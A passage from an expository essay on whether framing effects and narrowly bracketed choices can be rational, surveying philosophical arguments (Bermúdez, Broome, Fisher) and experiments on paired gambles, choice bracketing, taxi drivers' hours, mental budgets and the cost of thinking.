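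Preferences also have to guide action, a requirement Dohrn calls output-rationality, and he thinks quasi-cyclical preferences fail it. Bermúdez objects to cyclical preferences because, whatever the person chooses, they prefer something else. Dohrn replies that the same is true of Valjean, who knows that whether he gives himself up or stays silent, he prefers the other option under some description.

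Valjean could act on whichever description is most prominent in his mind, but then his choice might depend on an accident of attention. He could instead look for a good way to decide which description should be most prominent. Dohrn argues that if Valjean found one, it would settle what to do, and the quasi-cyclical preferences would have no further role.

Ivanković also wonders whether someone with such preferences could become a money pump. For example, a woman has inherited her father's watch, which runs slow. She prefers "my father's watch" to a new watch, but prefers a new watch to "a watch that runs slow". A dealer talks about how slow the old watch is, and she pays $5 to exchange it for a new one. The dealer then reminds her that the old watch was her father's, and she pays another $5 to exchange it back. She has lost $10 and has the watch she started with, although she knew throughout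 that both descriptions were of the same watch.

She loses money only if she acts on whichever description the dealer has just used. If her preferences don't lead her to trade, she loses nothing, but then it is less clear that they are preferences. Ivanković suggests they may be "quasi-preferences", meaning considerations a person weighs before deciding. In reply to Dohrn, Bermúdez says that what people do when they have quasi-cyclical preferences may fall short of conscious, deliberate and voluntary action. Dohrn answers that it is then unclear how the preferences can be rational, since rationality is closely connected with that kind of action.

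### Wishes, general preferences and missing rankings

Critics have offered several ways to describe Agamemnon's conflict without quasi-cyclical preferences. One is that people can have conflicting wishes but must resolve them to form a preference. Macbeth, another of Bermúdez's examples, wants to be king but also wants to do his duty to King Duncan, his guest. Dohrn proposes that if someone deliberately and voluntarily does one thing rather than another, they don't prefer the other. By this test, Macbeth did not prefer sparing Duncan when he killed him. Bermúdez sees Macbeth's later remorse as a sign that he still has both preferences, but Dohrn points out that Macbeth may have changed his mind or may still have conflicting wishes. Bermúdez doesn't accept so close a link between preference and action, and Dohrn admits that the dispute could become one about what "preference" means.

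In *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, Lau reads Agamemnon's preferences as general ones that hold only when all else is equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea in this sense may still choose tea over an expensive, watery coffee. Likewise, Agamemnon can prefer failing his people to murdering his daughter, all else being equal, and still have a single preference about what to do at Aulis once he has considered everything.

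Lau also explains the temptation case more simply. If resisting temptation is valuable, that value was part of the later reward all along, however the person described it. On this account, the person in the example undervalued the $11 at 9.17 and corrected the mistake by raising its value to 10.5. Dohrn adds that redescribing a reward can help by replacing the old preference with a new one. On either account, someone trying to resist temptation has good reason to use Bermúdez's technique, but they don't need to keep both preferences for it to work.

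Bermúdez replies that a person can't always combine the reasons from different frames into one overall preference, because some reasons lose their force when the person steps back from the frame. This may accurately describe how people think, but if stepping back makes Agamemnon care less about his daughter, he could be weighing the reasons badly, which wouldn't show that each reason deserves its own preference. Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, objects that the people in Bermúdez's examples know that both descriptions refer to the same outcome, so they can already think about it apart from either description. This undermines the claim that their preferences are only about framed outcomes.

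Sher and McKenzie are more sympathetic to Bermúdez. They agree that some framing effects are rational, but they explain this by rejecting completeness, the assumption that a rational person can rank any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. If a person is exactly indifferent between two jobs, one more dollar of pay for either job should settle the choice, but a person who has no ranking of the jobs may remain just as undecided.

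McKenzie and colleagues trace missing rankings to two causes. One is that people's values can be imprecise. Suppose someone scores jobs for interest and pay, and values a point of interest at somewhere between two and three points of pay. A job that scores 5 for interest and 5 for pay beats one that scores 4 and 6, because the extra point of interest is worth at least two points of pay and they give up only one. But if the second job scores 4 and 7.5, choosing the first means giving up 2.5 points of pay for one point of interest, and their values don't determine which job is better. If they take the first job when an advertisement stresses interest and the second when it stresses pay, neither choice goes against their values.

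The other cause is a conflict between values. The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between joining the fight against the Nazis and staying with his mother. The student accepts the duties of both a citizen and a son, but has no principle for deciding between them. Agamemnon faces much the same conflict between his duties as a commander and as a father.

Some framing effects are excusable because the person's values don't fully rank the options, provided the person never chooses an option that those values rank below another. Even then, the description isn't always a reason for the choice. If the person's values are imprecise, the wording may settle the choice much as a coin toss would, but if their values conflict, it can draw attention to a reason they already had.

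This defence may also cover some of the people in the disease problem. McKenzie and colleagues note that someone who cares only about the average number of lives saved is indifferent between the two programmes and can choose either. Someone else may have no settled way to compare a guaranteed 200 survivors with a chance of saving all 600. An experimenter could help separate these cases by raising the guaranteed number of survivors to 210. The indifferent person should now choose the sure programme under both wordings, while the undecided person might still switch programmes when the wording changes without going against their values.

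Agamemnon still has to sacrifice his daughter or refuse. Sher and McKenzie acknowledge that a full theory would have to explain which ways of reconciling conflicting values are rational. They add that the leading formal models don't help, because in those models the person has already combined their values into a complete ranking.

### Description invariance for people with limited knowledge

Someone who is perfectly rational and knows everything will evaluate a thing in the same way under every description. This rule may be too strict for people who don't know everything, so Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, keeps it but restates it for human beings. A history student who admires Cicero's speeches but is unimpressed by Tully's may not know that these are two names for the same man, in which case the student lacks knowledge but has not been inconsistent.

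Not knowing that two descriptions refer to the same thing doesn't always excuse responding to them differently. Fisher imagines a customer who tries on a yellow dress without knowing that it is by Givenchy, a brand she considers prestigious. A shop assistant then asks her to rate the fit of either "the yellow one" or "the Givenchy one". Because she has already tried on the dress, the brand gives her no further information about its fit. Rating "the Givenchy one" higher would therefore be snobbery.

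Fisher concludes that ignorance excuses a person for evaluating something differently under two descriptions only if the person thinks the descriptions might apply to different things, whose differences might justify the different evaluations. She adds a similar exception for different circumstances. A listener who takes "made 40 per cent of his shots" as a sign that other players usually make fewer can reasonably rate the player higher than if told he "missed 60 per cent".

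| Case | What the person doesn't know | Would the possible difference justify different evaluations? | Does the person break Fisher's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student of Cicero | That Cicero and Tully were the same man | Yes, two men could have given better and worse speeches | No |
| Dress customer | That the yellow dress is by Givenchy | No, the brand doesn't affect the fit | Yes |
| Basketball listener | How the player compares with others | Yes, it affects how good the player is | No |
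| Agamemnon | Nothing relevant | No possible difference | Yes, if he has both preferences |

People can therefore break description invariance, but whether they do depends on what they know and how they understand the words in context. Fisher doesn't ask whether the student should have known who Tully was, because ignorance can be blameworthy without being inconsistent. A possible weakness she mentions is that people might escape the rule by failing to work out what follows from their own beliefs. Someone who knows that 600 people are at risk and 200 will be saved, but never does the subtraction, might count as not knowing that 400 will die.

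Fisher argues that many apparent framing effects may not break the restated rule, so researchers should rule out the exceptions before weakening the rule to fit how people behave. She grants that Bermúdez has other arguments, and her argument doesn't settle the case of Agamemnon, who knows he is thinking about a single death.

### When two outcomes count as different

To apply Fisher's rule, we have to judge which differences would justify different evaluations. Other rules of consistency need a similar judgement, because a person accused of inconsistency can always reply that the options differed.

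In a 1993 example from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in a bowl but would have taken one if there had been two. By a standard rule of consistency, someone who chooses nothing over an apple shouldn't switch to that apple just because another one is available. But taking the last apple leaves none for anyone else, so the guest can consistently rank an apple from a bowl of two first, nothing second and the last apple third. This ranking has the same form as Agamemnon's, except that taking the last apple affects other people differently from taking one of two. Sen concluded that an observer can't tell whether choices are consistent without considering something outside them, such as the person's aims or values.

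The same move can rescue the usual choices between $30 and $45, which Tversky and Kahneman built on the pattern that Allais had found. Most people took a sure $30 over an 80 per cent chance of $45, but a 20 per cent chance of $45 over a 25 per cent chance of $30. These choices conflict with expected utility theory only if winning nothing is the same outcome in both. Suppose instead that winning nothing after refusing a sure $30 brings regret with a utility of −40, and that each dollar won is worth one unit. The 80 per cent chance of $45 is now worth

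0.80 × 45 + 0.20 × (−40) = 28,

which is less than the sure $30. In the other pair, winning nothing brings no such regret and is worth 0. The 20 per cent chance of $45 is worth 9 and the 25 per cent chance of $30 is worth 7.5, so both of the usual choices maximise expected utility.

Some people might feel regret that strongly. But if an observer can add any feature to an outcome, no pattern of choice is inconsistent. A person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea could say that tea chosen over coffee is a different outcome from tea refused for juice. Tversky raised this worry in a 1975 critique of expected utility theory. The axioms restrict people's choices only once someone has decided what counts as an outcome, and the theory has no rule for deciding that. Bermúdez's framed outcomes are an extreme case, because nobody can violate invariance if a new description is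 enough to make a new outcome.

In the early 1990s, the philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down mountaineering to stay at home.

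Maurice's preferences seem to run in a circle. He can reply that staying at home after refusing Rome is different from staying at home after refusing the mountains. His ranking is then

home, having refused Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ home, having refused the mountains.

Maurice's preferences no longer form a circle, but he now has to prefer one way of staying at home to the other. If refusing the mountains is cowardly and that is a reason against it, this preference is rational and his choices are consistent. If the difference gives him no reason to prefer either, the two count as the same outcome under Broome's rule, and his choices are inconsistent.

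Sen's guest passes this test if good manners are a reason to leave the last apple. Agamemnon fails it because his two descriptions pick out the same death. However he describes it, Iphigenia's death follows Artemis's will and is also the murder of his daughter. He therefore has a reason for it and a reason against it, but no reason to rank it differently under the two descriptions.

The two versions of the disease problem also fail the test when fully described, unless someone can identify a difference between 200 of 600 people being saved and the other 400 dying. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, argues that moral reasons may explain the reversals even in many of the standard experiments, so more framing effects could be rational than Bermúdez thinks. But if a person understands that both wordings describe the same programmes, any moral reason to choose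 the sure programme when people are "saved" is also a reason to choose it when people "die".

Thinking about something in a particular way can still change what happens. Lau describes a project that will succeed only if the person approaches it with the right mindset, such as the belief that people can become more intelligent. Doing the project with that mindset and doing it without have different results, so they are different options even under Broome's rule. The person then has a reason to adopt one way of thinking over another, and invariance still holds.

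A drawback of Broome's rule is that an observer can no longer show that someone is inconsistent without judging their reasons. Broome used this against followers of the philosopher David Hume who hold that reason can require a person's preferences to be consistent but can't criticise any single preference. If it is never irrational to prefer one thing to another, any difference is enough to make two outcomes distinct, and the consistency requirement rules nothing out. To call Maurice inconsistent, an observer has to claim that it is irrational to care which trip he refused before staying at home. Another observer, who thinks cowardice matters, could find the same choices consistent.

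## Checking choices that are sensible singly and bad together

A person can have a good reason for each of two choices and still get a combined result they have no reason to want. This can happen when the result depends on both choices but the person makes them one at a time, which economists call narrow bracketing. Someone who brackets broadly considers the possible combinations and picks the best one. An observer may find nothing wrong with either choice alone, so they also have to judge the two together.

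### The paired gambles

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to imagine facing two decisions at once. The instructions told them to examine both before answering.

| Decision | Option | Chose it |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: gain $240 for sure | 84% |
| | B: 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
| Second | C: lose $750 for sure | 13% |
| | D: 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

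Both majority choices are easy to defend. B is worth $250 on average, so a person who takes A gives up $10 of average value for certainty. C and D both lose $750 on average, but D offers a chance of losing nothing. Prospect theory was built to describe this pattern of caution over gains and gambling over losses.

But each student was really choosing one of four combinations. If separate draws settle the two gambles, the results are:

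| Combination | Possible results | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | Lose $510 for certain | −$510 |
| A and D | 25% chance of gaining $240, 75% chance of losing $760 | −$510 |
| B and C | 25% chance of gaining $250, 75% chance of losing $750 | −$500 |
| B and D | 6.25% chance of gaining $1,000, 37.5% chance of no change, 56.25% chance of losing $1,000 | −$500 |

B and C together have the same odds as A and D, but every result is $10 better. Even so, 73 per cent of the students chose A and D, and only 3 per cent chose B and C. When Tversky and Kahneman showed these two combinations to another 86 people as single gambles, all 86 chose the better one.

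This is a slightly weaker kind of dominance than in the raffle example, because A and D can sometimes turn out better. If D's loss doesn't happen and B's prize doesn't come up, which has a chance of about 19 per cent, a person who chose A and D gains $240, while one who chose B and C loses $750. B and C are still better because they offer a better set of chances before anyone draws, which Tversky and Kahneman call stochastic dominance. Someone who cares only about how much money they will have, and wants more of it, has no reason to choose A and D. Each of the other three combinations could suit somebody. A and C suit a person who will pay $10 to avoid all risk, and B and D suit a person who enjoys risk.

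The students' two answers look unrelated. If they were, we would expect 84 per cent of 87 per cent, or 73 per cent, to choose both A and D, and 73 per cent did.

Tversky and Kahneman also tried the problem with real money. They divided the amounts by 50, so that the sure gain was $4.80 and the sure loss $15, and told 126 people that one in ten of them would play the gambles they chose. A third decision, with only gains, ensured that nobody would finish with a loss. The dominated combination was chosen by 60 per cent, and the one that dominates it by 6 per cent. Real payment therefore didn't remove the pattern. But the mistake cost only 20 cents, and only if the person was picked to play, so the result is weak evidence about choices involving large sums.

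### Later tests of the same problem

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment in London with stakes of up to £10. They emailed participants the day before to say that each would receive £22 for taking part and might gain or lose from there, to give them time to think of the £22 as their own. Of the 53 people who played for real money, 28 per cent chose A and D. Another 45 people saw the four combinations already added up, and none chose A and D.

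That is less than half the rate in the original real-money version. However, the other 72 per cent weren't necessarily considering the two decisions together. The most popular combination in London was B and D, at 40 per cent, and a person who likes risk would choose it whether they considered the decisions together or separately. Only the choice of A and D shows which of these someone did.

The rate rose to 54 per cent choosing A and D when 48 people in London considered larger, imaginary gains and losses of up to £1,000. Rabin and Weizsäcker also put hypothetical choices to a representative sample of Americans. With the original dollar amounts, 66 per cent chose the dominated combination when the decisions were separate and 6 per cent when they were combined.

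In one of their new problems, people chose between no change and an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600, and then between losing $500 for sure and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Refusing the first gamble and taking the second leaves an even chance of losing $1,000 or breaking even. The opposite choices leave an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $100. In the simplest version, 53 per cent chose the worse combination when the decisions were separate, and 38 per cent still chose it when shown the combined outcomes. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this. Narrow bracketing can't explain the 38 per cent, because the outcomes had already been combined for them, so an observer can't assume that every dominated choice comes from deciding things separately.

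They estimated from all the survey choices that about 89 per cent of people bracket narrowly. The estimate relies on the strong assumption that everyone has the same attitude to risk, but it hardly changed when they allowed narrow and broad bracketers to differ. People with more education or better mathematical skills were not significantly less likely to choose dominated combinations.

### Who can fall into the trap

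Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that nearly anyone who brackets narrowly can make the kind of error shown in the original problem, even someone who isn't cautious over gains and reckless over losses. Their proof uses the risk premium, which is the average value a person would give up to replace a gamble with a sure sum.

For example, take a person who is always cautious and whose utility from a decision is the square root of the dollars it brings. A coin toss for $0 or $100 has an average value of $50 but is worth only as much to this person as a sure $25, because

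½ · √0 + ½ · √100 = 5 = √25.

The risk premium is $25. If the toss is for $300 or $400 instead, the average is $350 and the equivalent sure sum is about $348.20, so the premium is only about $1.80. Now the person faces two decisions:

- $26 for sure, or a toss for $0 or $100
- $348 for sure, or a toss for $300 or $400

Deciding separately, the person takes the sure $26 in the first choice and the toss in the second, and ends up with an even chance of $326 or $426. The opposite choices would have given an even chance of $348 or $448, which is $22 more either way. This person never faces a loss or seeks risk.

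The general argument has the same steps. Let L be a gamble, let L + m be the same gamble with m dollars added to every result, and let π be the risk premium. Suppose π(L) is larger than π(L + m). The person will accept a sure sum just above what L is worth to them, and will turn down a sure sum just below what L + m is worth to them. Had they taken the gamble L and the other sure sum instead, they would have faced the same risk and been better off by almost

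π(L) − π(L + m).

If π(L + m) is the larger premium, the same argument works with the roles reversed. The students' gambles are an example, because B is D with $1,000 added to each result.

The only people who avoid this are those whose risk premium stays the same whatever sum is added to the gamble, a pattern called constant absolute risk aversion. They include people who care only about a gamble's average payoff. According to Rabin and Weizsäcker, economists widely agree that this pattern is not the best description of how people choose. Rabin and Weizsäcker also show that someone who mostly considers the combined result but gives even a little weight to each decision on its own can be led into a dominated combination.

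The proof shows that such a pair of decisions exists, but not that people often face one. Rabin and Weizsäcker calculate that the average person in their survey could lose about $183 on a single pair with amounts ranging from a loss of $1,550 to a gain of $2,500, but that pair is designed to produce a loss. They add that most people face so many risky decisions that some pair among them may well have the same effect, and that choices which aren't strictly dominated can still be worse than others the person could have made.

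### How many people bracket narrowly

The paired gambles can show that a person isn't bracketing broadly, but they can't test for narrow bracketing, because any pair of answers fits it given some attitude to risk. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, designed experiments that could give evidence against either kind of bracketing. About 300 students in Canada each made five decisions, some of which had two parts on separate sheets. Only the sum of the two parts determined what a student was paid for or passed on to others.

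In the shopping experiment, students bought imaginary apples and oranges and received

pay = ⅖ · (√apples + √oranges)² dollars,

which rewards having some of each. A printed table gave the pay for every possible basket, so nobody had to work out the formula. One decision had these two parts:

| | Tokens to spend | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | Best basket if this were the only part | Best basket given the other part |
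|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shop | 30 | 3 | 3 | 5 apples, 5 oranges | 10 apples |
| Second shop | 24 | 3 | 2 | 4 apples, 6 oranges | 12 oranges |
| Total | | | | 9 apples, 11 oranges | 10 apples, 12 oranges |

Oranges are cheaper in the second shop, so a shopper should buy them there and get the apples in the first. That gives one more of each fruit and raises the pay from about $15.96 to $17.56. The students knew exactly what each basket was worth, so one who wanted more money could not defend the smaller total as a matter of taste.

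The other two experiments had a similar structure. In one, students divided tokens between two investments that paid out on different rolls of a die, and in the other they divided money between two strangers. Ellis and Freeman then worked out which kind of bracketing best described each student, allowing for the fact that some kinds fit more patterns of choice than others.

| Experiment | Students | Narrow | Broad | In between | Unclassified |
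|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing | 99 | 78% | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| Dividing money | 102 | 75% | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| Shopping | 101 | 67% | 27% | 5% | 1% |

Across the three experiments, narrow bracketing best described 74 per cent of students and broad bracketing 13 per cent, while 6 per cent fell in between. Under a stricter test, which allowed at most two small deviations from the pattern, 40 to 43 per cent of students bracketed narrowly. The share of broad bracketers varied much more between experiments than the share of narrow ones. Broad bracketing was most common in the shopping task, which had a correct answer, though Ellis and Freeman can't say whether that was the reason.

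In the two-part shopping decisions, narrow bracketers earned an average of $1.34 less than broad bracketers. But the broad bracketers' choices looked foolish when viewed one part at a time. In one part of the experiment with strangers, all ten broad bracketers gave $14 to one person and $2 to the other, which seems unfair. In the other part, they gave the first person nothing and the second $12, so each stranger received $14 in total. Looking at choices together can therefore show that someone chose sensibly, as well as that they chose badly.

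Narrow bracketers may not look at the other part. To test this, Ellis and Freeman ran the investment task online with 200 people and told half of them to examine both parts before buying. This made people more likely to look but hardly changed what they bought. Only two of the 200 bracketed broadly. In the version with the parts on separate tabs, 28 people opened both tabs before settling their choices in each of the two-part decisions, and 21 of them still bracketed narrowly. Those 21, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers, had all the information they needed and didn't combine it.

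Another possible defence is that combining the choices takes too much effort. Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, made combining them as easy as they could. They paid people online to decode strings of letters into numbers, a dull task that becomes more tiring as it goes on. One group chose between decoding 15 strings for a total of $6 and 30 strings for a larger total. Another group was told it had to decode 15 strings for $2, then chose between no extra strings for an extra $4 and 15 extra strings for a larger extra sum. Both groups had the same options in total, and to see this, people in the second group only had to add the required 15 strings and $2 to each option.

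In one version, the group that saw totals wanted an average of $2.88 to do the additional 15 strings, while the group that saw extras wanted $2.07. A third group, which had no required strings, wanted $2.31, so the group that saw extras behaved much like people with no required work. Fallucchi and Kaufmann conclude that saving mental effort can't justify ignoring the required work when taking it into account is this easy. That seems right about the addition itself, but a person may still have a general habit of reading only the options in front of them, and one experiment can't settle whether that habit is worth having.

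### Taxi drivers and daily targets

A taxi driver who decides each day when to stop faces a similar problem over time. Suppose a driver makes $40 an hour on busy days and $20 an hour on quiet ones, and goes home after making $240. The driver works 6 hours on a busy day and 12 on a quiet one, making $480 in 18 hours. Working 9 hours on each day would bring in $540, and working 12 hours on the busy day and 6 on the quiet one would bring in $600. Stopping at $240 makes sense if only that day matters, but over the two days it means working longer when the hourly pay is lower.

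In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (1997), Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock and colleagues reported that real drivers did something like this. In two of their three sets of records, drivers worked significantly fewer hours on days when they made more per hour. The pattern was strongest among inexperienced drivers, whose hours fell roughly in proportion to the rise in hourly earnings, as they would with a fixed daily target. Camerer and colleagues concluded that these drivers decided their hours one day at a time and aimed for a rough daily income.

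The economist Henry Farber disagreed in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), partly because they had measured hourly earnings by dividing the day's income by the hours worked. Any error in the recorded hours then produces the pattern by itself. If a driver makes $240 in 8 hours but the record says 10, the day looks both longer and worse paid than it was. Farber instead used records of individual trips by 21 drivers to estimate the chance of stopping after each fare. He found that it depended mainly on how long the driver had been working and only slightly on how much the driver had made.

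Farber returned to the question in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2015), using electronic records of New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more, whether or not they could have expected the higher earnings, and few showed a strong tendency to do the opposite. New drivers who responded least to better pay were more likely to quit, and those who stayed responded more as they gained experience.

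This is strong evidence that most New York drivers don't simply stop at a fixed daily sum, but it doesn't show that the day's takings have no effect. In *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (2021), Neil Thakral and Linh Tô found that drivers were more likely to stop after making more money, and that money made late in the shift had a larger effect than money made early. A fixed daily target can't explain the difference in timing, because a dollar counts equally towards the target whenever it arrives. Drivers' expectations may instead adjust during the day, so that an unexpectedly good hour feels like a gain until they get used to it.

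Even a driver who does keep to a target has less information than the students with the paired gambles, who could see both decisions on one page. On a busy Monday, the driver doesn't know whether Tuesday will be quiet. Twelve hours at the wheel may also be dangerous or exhausting, and a driver with children may need to be home at a certain time. To show that the target was a mistake, an observer would need to know what the driver could have predicted and how much the driver minded long days.

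### When separate budgets make sense

Many people also divide their money into separate budgets, such as one for food and one for entertainment, and treat a dollar in one as different from a dollar in another. Tversky and Kahneman's theatre problem shows how this can affect a choice. Of 183 people who imagined finding at the theatre that they had lost a $10 bill, 88 per cent said they would still pay $10 for a ticket. Of 200 who imagined having lost a ticket they had bought for $10, only 46 per cent said they would buy another. Both groups were $10 poorer and had to decide whether to spend $10 on the play. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people add the prices of the two tickets together, so the play seems to cost $20, but don't count the lost bill as part of the play's cost.

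Ellis and Freeman distinguish mental budgeting, in which a person divides a total among categories, from narrow bracketing, in which a person makes separate choices without considering them together. Someone can set an entertainment budget after considering all their income and needs, which is broad bracketing, and then use it to avoid reconsidering everything each time they buy a ticket.

In *Choice Simplification* (2020), Botond Kőszegi and Filip Matějka work out when mental budgets are a good idea. Ellis and Freeman describe the theory as explaining mental budgets as a response to the effort of paying attention. In Kőszegi and Matějka's model, a person's tastes and opportunities keep changing, and keeping track of them takes effort. Budgets are useful for groups of things that can easily replace each other. Suppose a person likes films and concerts about equally, and one evening out makes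 them want another less. A good film is mostly a reason to skip this week's concert, and only slightly a reason to spend more on going out. The person can fix the total at, say, $60 a month and think only about how to divide it. They lose little by ignoring the rest of their finances, because the best total would rarely be far from $60.

By the same reasoning, a budget can stop being sensible when circumstances change. If the person's rent doubles, the best amount to spend on entertainment may fall well below $60, and keeping the old budget to save effort would then mean overspending by a lot. Price changes can also cause problems. Justine Hastings and Jesse Shapiro found in *Fungibility and Consumer Choice* (2013) that when petrol became more expensive, American households switched from premium to regular far more than they would have after an equal loss of income from another source. The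 households seem to have been protecting a petrol budget, even though they could have cut back on something they valued less.

Budgets can also help with self-control, which is a separate purpose from managing attention. Ellis and Freeman cite work by Simone Galperti (2019), in which a person sets budgets to curb their own tendency to spend too much now, while leaving room to respond to changing tastes within each category. A driver's daily target might similarly make it harder to go home early on a slow day. The Icelanders with both savings and overdrafts may have benefited if keeping the two apart held their spending down. Without evidence that it did, the separation had no known benefit to set against the interest they paid.

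### Beliefs that don't meet

People can keep their beliefs separate, as well as their choices. The philosopher David Lewis gave an example in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs were in fragments, each consistent in itself, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. One contained the direction of the street, another the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel.

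Suppose a creek runs beside the railway and someone with Lewis's beliefs wants to follow it north. If they are thinking about the railway, which they believe runs north–south, they will set off along the creek. If they have just walked down the street, they may reason that the railway is parallel to it, so the creek must run east–west and won't take them north. Each decision is sensible given the beliefs behind it, but the two sets of beliefs contradict each other.

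Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo argue in *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021) that to explain what people do, we have to say both what information they have and what each piece of it is available for. Someone who can spell "dreamt" without hesitation may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt", because the spelling is available for writing the word but not for searching by its last letters. A full description of the person would therefore pair each purpose with the information the person can use for it.

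This plausibly describes many people in the bracketing experiments. Those who opened both tabs had seen the prices in both parts and could use each part's prices to decide that part, but didn't use them to decide the other. It also explains how a person can know everything needed to avoid a mistake and still make it. But Elga and Rayo's theory is about how to describe minds, and describing how someone failed to use information in a decision doesn't show that the decision was good. When Lewis noticed that his three beliefs conflicted, he didn't defend them as a set, but concluded that both the street and the railway ran roughly northeast–southwest.

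### What coherence within each part excuses

If a choice makes sense given everything the person was considering, it is unfair to say that they don't know what they want or can't judge a gamble. The students who took A and D had attitudes to risk that many people share. Making sensible separate choices can also excuse a bad combined result if the person couldn't have known about the other choice, as with the driver who can't foresee Tuesday. Sensible separate choices are also enough when the choices don't affect each other. For example, a person who values every extra dollar equally can decide each money gamble separately and will always reach a combination with the best average.

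Rabin and Weizsäcker consider a more ambitious defence and reject it for their own experiment. People may care about each gain or loss as news, apart from its effect on their total wealth. A person who hears about one investment on Monday and another on Friday will feel two separate pleasures or disappointments, so it may be rational to consider each investment on its own. But in the paired gambles, people learned both results at the same time, and the only news was the total.

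The fact that each choice was sensible on its own doesn't excuse someone who could see both, cared about the total and had no reason to keep them apart. In the paired gambles, that person gave up $10 because they didn't add two short lists of numbers. They can reject the dominated pair once they see the sums without changing their attitude to risk, by applying the same caution and the same hope of avoiding a loss to the combined results.

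## Counting the cost of thinking

Someone who ends up with the worse pair of gambles could say that combining the options wasn't worth the trouble. Tversky and Kahneman accepted a version of this defence in 1981, writing that the effort of looking for other frames can sometimes justify acting on the one that comes most readily to mind. But they thought prospect theory and an analysis of framing explained the details of their results better than ad hoc "appeals to the notion of cost of thinking".

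Their complaint is fair, because anyone can say after a bad choice that thinking harder would have taken too much effort. To be more than an excuse, a theory of mental effort has to predict when people will make the effort, or what kind of mistake they will make when they don't.

### Choosing how to choose

A way of making a choice is resource-rational if it makes the best use of limited time, attention and computing capacity. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, made this idea the basis of a research programme in psychology. To apply it, list the procedures the person is able to carry out. For each one, take the average payoff of the choices it leads to and subtract the average cost of using it:

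value of a procedure = expected payoff − expected cost of thinking.

The best procedure is the one with the highest average payoff after subtracting the effort it takes. Suppose a person can accept a problem as someone has described it, or can redescribe it in other ways before choosing. Accepting the frame gives an average payoff of 8 and takes effort worth 0.5, for a net value of 7.5. Redescribing the problem gives an average payoff of 10 but takes effort worth 3, for a net value of 7. The person does better to accept the frame, although an observer who ignores the effort sees only a loss of 2.

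If the payoffs grow and the effort stays the same, redescribing soon becomes the better procedure.

| Stakes | Take the frame as given | Redescribe the problem |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| 1.25 times as large | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 | 12.5 − 3 = 9.5 |
| 10 times as large | 80 − 0.5 = 79.5 | 100 − 3 = 97 |

The rule therefore makes a prediction. If people accept frames to save effort, framing effects should shrink as the stakes rise.

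### What larger stakes do

The stakes in many experiments are so small that careless answers may be the best ones. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, had 999 people make 20 choices each. Some choices were between lotteries, and others were between two fixed sums, at least one of which people had to work out, such as $23 and 0.8 × $30. In the simpler riskless choices, the right answer was always worth $1 more than the wrong one. But only one person in five received a bonus, and it depended on one of their 20 choices, so choosing the right answer added an average of one cent to a person's expected bonus.

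The participants also received $7.50 for about 35 minutes, or roughly one cent every three seconds. Someone who valued their time at that rate would lose by spending more than three extra seconds on the multiplication. Among people who made all their choices before the researchers tested their understanding of the options, 24 per cent of the riskless choices were for the smaller sum. In the real-money version of the paired gambles, avoiding the dominated pair was worth two cents on average.

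This is a good defence of the participants, but it also makes their mistakes weak evidence of what they would do with a month's pay. The evidence on larger stakes gives only limited support to the cost of thinking as an explanation for mistakes. Bernheim and colleagues told some people, selected at random, that they would lose any bonus if they filled in a table of the options' prizes and chances incorrectly. The share of lottery tables with errors fell from 13 to 9 per cent. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023), Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 students in Nairobi on four well-known errors of judgement, with no payment for good answers, an ordinary payment or a very large one. The very large payments made students take 40 per cent longer to answer, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all.

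Results on framing don't support the prediction either. In Kühberger's 2002 experiment with real payments, the usual framing effect appeared only with the larger amounts, which is the opposite of what the rule implies.

One explanation is that people can only choose among procedures they know about. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people facing a decision are normally unaware that it could be framed differently, or that another frame might change their preference. These people don't know that redescribing the problem is an option, so raising the stakes makes them think longer, but within the same frame. They may have the excuse that nobody showed them another description, but they never decided that finding one wasn't worth the effort.

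### Paying for attention

A person may also ignore information that is free to read, because taking it in uses attention. The economist Christopher Sims developed this idea, called rational inattention, in 2003. He measured attention by how much it reduces a person's uncertainty. If there are two possibilities with probabilities p and 1 − p, the uncertainty is

H = −p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p),

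which is 0.69 when the chances are even and zero when the person is certain. In the simplest version of the theory, each unit of uncertainty that a person removes costs an amount λ, and people decide how much to learn before they choose.

In 2015 Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out how such a person would choose from a list of options. If option i is worth vᵢ, the chance of choosing it is

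P(i) = qᵢ · e^(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ qⱼ · e^(vⱼ/λ),

where qᵢ is how often the person would choose option i on average across all the situations they think possible.

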